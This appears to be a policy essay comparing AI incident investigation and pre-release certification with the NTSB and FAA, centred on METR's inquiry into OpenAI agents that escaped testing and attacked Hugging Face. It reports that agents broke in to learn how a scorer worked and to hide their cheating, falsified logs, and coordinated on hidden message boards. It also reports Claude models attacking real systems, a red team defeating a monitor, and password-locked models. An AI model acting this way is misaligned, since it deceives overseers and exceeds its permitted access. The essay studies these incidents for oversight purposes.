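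Wijk and colleagues could at least check how complete their data was. They looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimated that their data covered a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did there. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' workspaces, which wiped recent activity while the agents were still running. A duty to preserve evidence after an incident would have come too late for that material, which could only have been saved by a recorder that was already running, like an airliner's.

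The NTSB can question witnesses under oath. The METR team asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers and talked to nine in some depth. Wijk and colleagues describe many of the researchers as forthcoming, but the team could not have required anyone to answer. The NTSB had the power to demand Boeing's fuel-tank study but did not know it existed. The METR team knew about the May message boards because OpenAI had mentioned them in public, but it had no right to see the records.

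The two investigations differ most in how they determine the cause. In a crash investigation, the board's members vote on the probable cause, and the manufacturer takes no part in the analysis. The METR team could describe much of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but its terms did not let it examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on the team's work, but the team did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. If the NTSB had run the inquiry, OpenAI's version would have gone into the public docket as one party's submission, and the board would have published its own conclusion.

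METR published its report four weeks after the agreement, whereas the NTSB aims for 12 to 24 months. Speed is valuable when developers replace their models within months. However, the public received far less of the underlying evidence than an NTSB docket can hold. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

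Nobody in the inquiry was responsible for checking whether OpenAI made its planned fixes, which were outside the METR team's scope. The NTSB, by contrast, publicly tracks which of its recommendations have been carried out. In October, METR published the results of a related three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities. The work was useful, but they again needed OpenAI's consent to access an internal system.

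### Falsified logs and unreliable analysts

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the log to show a different action from the one they had taken. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

Shneiderman and the CSET researchers both wanted an equivalent of the flight recorder for AI, and their concern was whether companies would install one and what it should store. The OpenAI case adds another requirement, that the agent must be unable to access the recorder. Designers of flight recorders did not have to worry that the aircraft would edit the record. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence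 of misbehaviour.

Accurate logs are of little use if nobody can read them, and the three investigators could not get through these transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This analysis was often hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent". They describe the agents as often unreliable and expect that some errors remain.

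The choice of model made this worse. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's log it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. Copies of the same model had also joined the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a natural check, although OpenAI might have objected to giving its transcripts to a competitor's system.

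They also depended on OpenAI to make the tool work. The model's safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. OpenAI then raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The NTSB relies on manufacturers as well, but several parties with different interests usually take part in a crash investigation, and an airline's engineers have reason to challenge a bad explanation from the engine's manufacturer. In this inquiry, OpenAI had built the model, run the test, kept the logs and supplied the software used to read them.

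Wijk and colleagues are probably right that they could not have done the work without AI in the time they had. A year would have allowed much more checking by hand, though not a complete reading of the evidence. Any government investigator of a similar incident would face the same volume of evidence and would need AI tools that it had tested beforehand, preferably on its own computers.

### Demands for a government inquiry

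Members of Congress began writing to OpenAI before METR published anything. In a letter dated 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) told the company that the breach raised serious questions about how rigorously it secured and monitored its testing environments. The consumer group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation after reports that the agents had compromised a second company. Representative Casar's office later sent an oversight letter that also raised other cases. Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed on 4 August that, during its tests, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services, and the testing firm Irregular had identified a separate incident.

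Letters like these can embarrass a company but cannot force it to answer. A state investigation has more force, and Alabama opened one, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). But a state investigation is likely to focus on whether the company broke the law, which gives the company's engineers reason to say as little as possible. Congress kept the NTSB's findings out of damages suits to avoid that problem.

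After METR's report came out, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, criticized the limits on the investigation and compared the case to a plane crash. He argued that the public would be furious if one of the aircraft's manufacturers limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Fortune took up the point and called for a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and make frontier companies cooperate.

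Wildeford's comparison is fair about scope. Even in the TWA 800 investigation, Boeing had no say over which months or subjects the NTSB could examine. The comparison is weaker as a prediction of public anger, because a crash that kills everyone on board creates a demand for answers that no company can resist, while the Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries. Public pressure alone may not be enough to produce independent investigations of AI failures at this stage, so governments that want them will have to require them by law.

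Evidence that the dates mattered came within days. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cited a New York Times report that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data on only a single week. The agreed period was longer, but virtually all the transcripts the METR team reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so "a single week" is close to what happened in practice. The letter also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had apparently used to communicate for weeks. If the posts are genuine, the operation was broader than the one the METR team had permission to study. An investigator free to set its own dates could have examined this activity too.

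The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was opening an inquiry in the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" in its own report. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September. Unlike METR, a Senate inquiry can compel evidence, but Hawley's subcommittee deals with disaster management and would need outside experts to interpret that evidence.

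By then, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had proposed a permanent body in a September Guardian article. (This is not the Arnold who co-wrote CSET's *AI Accidents*.) Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes much of the article. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and several attorneys general had shown interest, but Arnold and Llerena argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

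They wanted Congress to create a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff and money to examine the AI systems involved, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. In return, companies would be assured that the investigator could open a case only when clear triggers were met and had to confine itself to the incident. The law would also protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a company did not face several investigations of the same event.

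The proposal would fix most of what was wrong with the OpenAI inquiry. It would also make good use of METR, whose staff know how to read agents' transcripts and would no longer need a company's permission to do so. But two of its assurances need care. The triggers for an investigation would have to be broader than California's reporting thresholds, because this breach did not meet those thresholds and the investigator could not have opened a case. And if a rule confines an investigation to "the incident", Congress would have to let the investigator decide when the incident began. OpenAI set the start at 26 June, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

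Arnold and Llerena conceded that the breach was less severe than a plane crash, but called it serious and costly. They thought it was unlikely to be the last or the worst, and argued that luck was no substitute for the law.

### METR's case for voluntary access

Wijk and colleagues took a kinder view of the arrangement than its critics did. They thanked OpenAI for letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, and wrote that this "sets an excellent precedent" for independent inquiries into misbehaving AI. The praise has some merit, because OpenAI could have refused. After the investigators told OpenAI that the earlier data was inadequate, it gave them three times as many days as it had first planned and more than four times as many transcripts.

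The inquiry also corrected the public account. According to early reports, the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. The METR team concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get cheating past it. Arnold and Llerena relied on this finding from a voluntary investigation when they argued for compulsory ones, writing that the agents' goal "wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it".

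Because access is voluntary, METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they were conscious that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims.

They deserve credit for disclosing this, which few investigators would do. But readers cannot tell which passages they softened or which redactions they might otherwise have fought. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation, however honest, will face the same pressure, and it will be greatest after the worst incidents, when the company has the most to hide. The NTSB faces less pressure because Boeing cannot respond to a harsh report by shutting the board out of the next investigation.

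Whether the precedent holds depends on what other companies do, and the early evidence is encouraging. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, on better terms than OpenAI's. The first period is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

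That inquiry led to the discovery of a fourth incident before it had reported anything. A company that knows an outsider will examine its records has good reason to recheck them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained the fourth. It then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

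### Finding a cause in training

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and that independent researchers lead the inquiries into the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. METR had documented 44 such cases at the major developers in a report that May. A narrow first inquiry could quickly establish basic facts. A full one might take weeks or months, and would examine whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would deal with the cause.

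For this METR thought investigators would need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
- interviews with staff;
- a search of the training data, using AI classifiers, to count how often similar incidents had happened during training;
- for the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

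At OpenAI, the METR team had most of the transcripts and the interviews. It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and had no access to the training data.

The list is long because nobody writes a model's behaviour down as a set of rules. In reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If an agent cheated during training and scored well, it may become more likely to cheat again. Training from months earlier may therefore explain something an agent did in July, and a log from July will not contain that explanation.

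A flight recorder is easier to interpret than an agent's transcript, because engineers know from the design how the aircraft should have responded to each control. The transcript is more like a cockpit voice recording, since it includes the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. That reasoning is valuable evidence, but it may not be the real explanation of what the model did.

After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported in July that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model's written reasoning repeatedly stated. Anthropic later decided that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. These tests revealed behavior that the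 log alone could not have shown. When the researchers made the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An AI investigator could test how events might have gone differently, which the NTSB could not do with the pilots of the jet near Washington. It could not learn how they would have responded to an earlier warning, but a researcher with access to an AI model can put it back in the same position hundreds of times and see what it does. The METR team could not do this because OpenAI had locked away its main model. The method also has limits, because a model may behave differently when it treats the situation as a test. When Anthropic replayed a similar scenario with two newer models, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The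 company is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

Anthropic's search of the training data gave less clear results. The habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks had not directly rewarded it. Adding exercises designed to teach better conduct made it rarer. Even with full access to its own models, staff and data, the company could not identify a single root cause.

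An outside investigator should expect to be in the same position fairly often. It would also need the developer's computers and engineers for much of the work, as the NTSB needs Boeing's. Retraining a frontier model without part of its data would probably be too expensive to do except rarely. But even though the NTSB never established for certain what ignited the fuel vapour in TWA 800, it could still show that the tank should not have been so easy to ignite. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An investigator could have found this from the network settings, and recommended that every other developer check theirs, long before anyone understood why the models behaved as they did.

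## Certifying AI models before release as the FAA certifies aircraft

An investigator can recommend that developers check their network settings, but only a regulator can stop a developer that refuses. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Under his proposal, frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that was too dangerous.

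Amodei had previously favoured transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to a company summary that shares the essay's title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

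### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay. The framework is a set of recommendations that lawmakers would still have to turn into a bill, although Amodei calls it a legislative proposal. It gives lawmakers several options for the power to block a model.

The rules would apply to a developer that meets two conditions. It must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to test its models for four risks:

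- help with biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

The developer would publish the results, along with a report on its overall risks at least every six months. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to regularly engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating where it disagreed, a right METR's team at OpenAI did not have.

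A government agency could act if the developer failed to publish the required documents or get an evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines or forbid the developer to release further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict the use of models already on the market.

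Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", since an agency that can block a model could reward a friendly company or punish a critic. Anthropic lists three safeguards that lawmakers could combine. The law could require the agency to ask a court to impose any penalty, with temporary orders allowed in an emergency. It could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers quickly challenge its decisions in court.

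The framework is weaker than FAA type certification because a developer could release a model without anyone's approval, and the agency would intervene only if it found one of the four violations. The agency's power to intervene is closer to the FAA's power to ground a fleet. The evaluator reviews a periodic report, so a developer could release a much more capable model between reviews with only its own account of the risks.

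The second safeguard would widen the gap, because it would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment. The FAA can refuse a certificate if its own engineers are not satisfied. The AI agency would have to accept an evaluation that its staff thought was wrongly reassuring, unless they could show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. Court review is the better protection against political abuse, because a judge can overturn a biased decision while leaving the agency's experts free to make honest ones.

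Amodei also wrote that the most powerful AI systems may come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for more aggressive rules than those he proposed. He did not specify these rules, and argued that governments should design policy for the dangers now emerging while preparing to respond faster to new ones. An unsafe airliner harms people only when somebody flies it, so the FAA can prevent harm by grounding it. Nuclear material is dangerous as soon as anyone has it, which is why governments control who may make and hold it. An equivalent rule for AI would have to apply before a model exists.

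### Gates before training and before deployment

Approval at release may come too late. In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased research model attacked another company during a test, and a certificate required for sale would not have stopped it.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for a licensing system, addresses this by adding a gate before training. It follows the FAA's type certification closely, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in the FAA's role. The process applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has five phases:

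1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Projects below the threshold go no further.
2. It applies for permission to train, describing the model's design and data, the training schedule, and the safety and security measures. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training.
3. While training goes on, the agency draws up a "certification basis", the list of requirements for legal deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
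4. The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model passes, the agency issues a card stating where and how the developer may deploy it.
5. Monitoring continues after release, and the agency can order a recall.

The predictions are the most original part of the plan. A developer that overestimated its model's abilities would have to pay for precautions it didn't need, and one that underestimated them would risk a pause in training or closer scrutiny. This would give developers a financial reason to learn to forecast what a training run will produce. A badly wrong forecast would also be a sign to the agency that the developer did not understand its own model.

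*Certified Safe* justifies using the FAA as a model by citing its record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure predates the 2025 collision near Washington, but the collision was mainly a failure to keep two aircraft apart, so it is weak evidence of how well the FAA checks designs.

The plan sorts its own problems into shallow, blurry and deep, and rates five as deep. One is that a company could secretly use an uncertified model internally, or get one model certified and deploy another. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it seems less capable until someone enters the password. Comparing the certified model with the one in use would help, but the methods are immature, and the plan relies partly on whistleblowers.

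The second is writing the certification basis. FAA rules for large aircraft contain thousands of conditions, each addressing a way people could get hurt. For example, a flight attendant must have an emergency means of entering the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Regulators could write that rule because they could foresee the situation. They might not foresee a harm from AI until it happened, and a model could meet every condition and still be dangerous because of how separate weaknesses combine. Amodei reports a version of this problem from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He says a rigid list of requirements is very likely to direct 95 per cent of compliance work at things that matter little, while omitting some of the largest risks.

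Third, developers lack reliable experiments for showing that a model meets each requirement. Fourth, a fixed threshold for computing power becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* estimated that training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied cost over $150 million in 2024, and projected that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. An agency that kept the threshold would have to examine many small developers, and one that raised it would miss dangerous models. Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions would exempt small developers, including any that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Fifth, certification causes delay, which is also the main complaint of those who oppose licensing altogether.

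### Why approval may fit frontier AI poorly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what makes approval regulation work, using the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as their case. Most of their analysis also applies to the FAA. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with the regulator's power to stop a firm from proceeding based on the results. This veto gives the regulator control over the tests, because a company that ignores its instructions cannot sell the product.

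A drug regulator knows what it is approving because the molecule will not change. Developers and their customers can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and any of these changes may alter the danger. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators then cannot easily pool evidence as they do from thousands of patients who take the same pill, because data from two businesses using differently modified versions of a model may not be comparable.

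Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on harms such as liver damage, and can estimate their likelihood from a trial. AI experts may be unable to estimate the likelihood of the harms they can list, and may not have thought of others. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody had imagined one.

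Enforcement is the other major obstacle. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise in return for approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. AI developers disclose far less than drug companies or banks, and a developer that disliked the rules might move to another country.

Carpenter and Ezell think governments could meet these conditions later, and recommend starting with lighter rules and learning from them. American drug law developed in that order. A 1906 act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and a 1962 law required proof that a drug worked. Carpenter and Ezell see registration, incident reports and better tests as sources of the evidence an AI certifier would need. This supports GovAI's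 case for reporting near misses, since an agency can write better containment rules if it has seen how containment fails.

They admit that if regulators wait, the most severe risks could appear before the rules are ready. The 1930s law came after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. If the first such disaster in AI involved a biological weapon, it could kill far more. Gradual regulation is therefore easier to defend for fraud and bad medical advice than for the four risks on Anthropic's list.

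### How engineers show that an aircraft is safe

The FAA's standards for aircraft systems require that a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on the rule, defines this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each potentially catastrophic fault comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit for all such faults together of one per ten million hours. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic ones and divided the limit equally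 among them. The FAA says it keeps the resulting value because aircraft designed under this system have proved acceptably safe in service.

Nobody could verify such a number by flying the aircraft and waiting. Suppose that failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be long enough that an aircraft exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a failure:

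e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

One aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340,000 years without a failure, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 4.7 billion hours.

Software makes this worse because it doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start and appear when an input triggers them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

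They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that the last bug that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. Testing can therefore show that software is fairly reliable, but not that it is reliable enough to be trusted with an airliner.

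The FAA therefore starts from the design. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They add backups, such as a second hydraulic system, and keep them apart from the main systems so that one fire or burst pipe cannot disable both. They then work backwards from each catastrophe to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, and a pair of independent parts that each fail at that rate can come close to the target, because the probability of both failing is the product of their separate probabilities. The FAA treats this calculation as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

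To catch software errors, certifiers rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in the requirements, design and code. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, requires a stricter process when an error would have worse consequences. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. Their tests must also exercise each condition in the program's decisions and show that each one can change the outcome by itself. This process provides evidence that competent people looked for errors systematically, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

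### What could replace design analysis for an AI model

The most valuable part of DO-178C, tracing software's behaviour to written requirements, has no direct equivalent for a trained model. Engineers cannot trace the model's behaviour this way because it comes from training rather than from anything they wrote. The rule against single points of failure applies much better to AI models, because engineers must assume that a part will fail but need not predict how.

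In Anthropic's incidents, one configuration error, an unintended internet connection, let its models into other organisations' systems. By the standards of aircraft design, a single error should not have been enough. A certifier could require at least two barriers that would fail for different reasons, such as a network with no outside connection and a separate system that shuts down an agent when it contacts an unknown address. An inspector could check both without understanding why the model behaves as it does.

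Barriers help only if they are independent. Butler and Finelli warned that separately written versions of a program may contain the same mistakes, and that no practical experiment could rule this out at the level of reliability aircraft need. AI developers face the same problem when one model monitors another. METR's team faced it when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse logs partly written by copies of the same model. A certifier could require a monitor from another developer, but models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same problems.

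Barriers are also harder to maintain after release. A model that is useful to the public has to browse the web, write code and handle people's accounts, so it cannot stay offline. The certifier would therefore have to rely more on evidence about the model itself.

Testing can supply some of the evidence needed to certify a model, because a computer can run the model through millions of conversations at once. About three million conversations without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in a million goes badly wrong. Such a test is feasible, though a person or a program has to judge every answer. But at that rate, a model that handled 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day. The figure also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

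The calculation does not work for deliberate misuse. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events, such as lightning and bird strikes, that engineers must allow for. But two of Anthropic's four risks, biological weapons and cyberattacks, largely concern people who want to do harm. They would keep trying atypical requests until one got past the safeguards, so a regulator could learn little about them from a low average failure rate. A regulator could learn more from expert attackers hired to break the safeguards, although their failure would show only that they could not do it in the time they had.

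Aviation has a precedent for certifying equipment without calculating a probability of harm. The FAA found that emergency evacuations vary too much to calculate the chance that failed exits or emergency lighting would matter. It therefore exempts this equipment from the numerical rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly require secure storage of the model's weights, independent barriers around tests and a proven way to shut agents down. The regulator would then be certifying the precautions around a model without certifying that the model itself was safe.

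### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Even a sound standard needs someone competent and honest to apply it. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe*, but it cannot check everything itself, so for decades the FAA has authorised manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf.

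Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, an updated version of an older airliner. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS could act on the reading of one sensor because the rule against single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels lower. The FAA allows major failures up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The NTSB pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many simultaneous alarms and warnings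 that a failed sensor would set off.

In AI, as in aviation, whoever classifies a hazard largely decides how much evidence the certifier will demand. A developer that concludes its model could not seriously help an attacker will have little left to prove about its safeguards. Evaluators must therefore be free to reject the developer's list of dangers and its severity estimates, as well as to check its test results. Anthropic's framework allows this by requiring evaluators to state whether they agree with the developer's overall assessment of each risk.

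Concealment made the mistake worse. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. *Certified Safe* suggests that AI companies would have more reason than Boeing to behave well. Boeing seldom needs approval for a new type of aircraft, but a frontier developer constantly needs approval for new models, so an angry regulator could make it fall behind its rivals. This is plausible, but competition could also have the opposite effect. Boeing had already rushed the MAX because of competition, and an AI company that expects to lose its lead within months may be even more tempted to hide a result that would delay a release.

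Congress reformed certification in 2020 but did not end delegation. Among other things, it told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. An AI agency would probably have to delegate too, because it would start with far fewer experts than the FAA and compete with some of the world's richest companies to hire more. *Certified Safe* notes that the government employs only about 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI.

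Licensed private evaluators would avoid the worst feature of the MAX arrangement, which was that the people checking the aircraft worked for its manufacturer. But they could still depend on developers for their income. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the lenient ones will get more work, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers, and that a common fund pay them. Random assignment is the most important measure, because evaluators would no longer lose their next job for writing a harsh report.

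Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has published a proposal for a self-regulatory body for AI. The best-known American example of such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could pay industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while frontier AI has only a few developers, who could easily agree on tests that they all already passed. Licensed evaluators are safer, provided that a government agency assigns them and has enough staff to repeat some of their work.

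Neither arrangement is ready. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. OpenAI published its framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's framework for specifying the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and the institutions that would assess models. A law could create the power to block a model long before anyone could use that power well.

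### Incumbents and delay

Critics of licensing say it protects established companies. A new developer may not be able to afford the lawyers, evaluators and months of tests that a large one can. Research on product approval also suggests that companies with a longer record tend to get faster decisions, according to *Certified Safe*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it proposes, since it would be one of the first companies able to comply with them.

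The usual reply to concerns about competition is that the rules would exempt small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure. Competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups could qualify. Even a company with no sales would be covered if it trained large enough models and spent more than $1 billion a year on research. But such a company can probably afford an evaluation, and *Certified Safe* proposes subsidising new entrants from industry fees. The effect on competition is a weak reason to reject the rules, though it is a reason to design them carefully.

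Delay is the more serious objection. *Certified Safe* argues that regulators become quicker with practice, citing the FDA's median review time for a new drug, which fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But developers now replace frontier models within months, so even an 11-month review could last longer than the model's commercial life. *Certified Safe* also addresses the fear that the United States would lose its lead over China if approvals were slow. It answers that the same process would protect models from theft, which could also end that lead.

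Amodei also worries about slow regulators. Elsewhere in his essay he complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he asks for faster approval of treatments developed with AI. His view is consistent because he thinks that AI will make new drugs safer and more predictable, but that AI models themselves are becoming more dangerous. Still, an AI agency could become as cautious as the one he criticises, because people blame officials for approving a product that kills but rarely notice the benefits lost when officials delay a safe one.

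Some opponents of certification would let companies release what they liked and rely on lawsuits to make them pay for any damage. *Certified Safe* objects that the largest AI disasters could cost more than the responsible company is worth, and that victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands how the model works. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for approval where the possible harm is catastrophic, but it is a useful addition. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

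Anthropic's framework largely avoids delay by not requiring approval before release, but this also gives up the main strength of type certification. Under the framework, developers would have to publish a new account of the risks when a model is materially more capable than their earlier ones in one of the four areas, or when they release a model of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. As a compromise, lawmakers could require approval in those two cases and leave other releases alone. The agency would then review only a few models a year. Its staff could start work during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and finish most of the review by the time the developer was ready to release the model.

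## What Congress, the White House and the states took from the aviation model

By December 2026, federal officials and members of Congress had tried or proposed a version of most of what the FAA does, and had begun to build a reporting channel with some features of ASRS. It is hard to tell how much aviation's example influenced them. After the summer's incidents, they mostly cited national security and the incidents themselves as their reasons, and in several statements they did not mention aviation.

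### The licensing debate of 2023

When Congress first debated rules for general-purpose AI, in the spring and summer of 2023, the leading idea was to license its development. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's for drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

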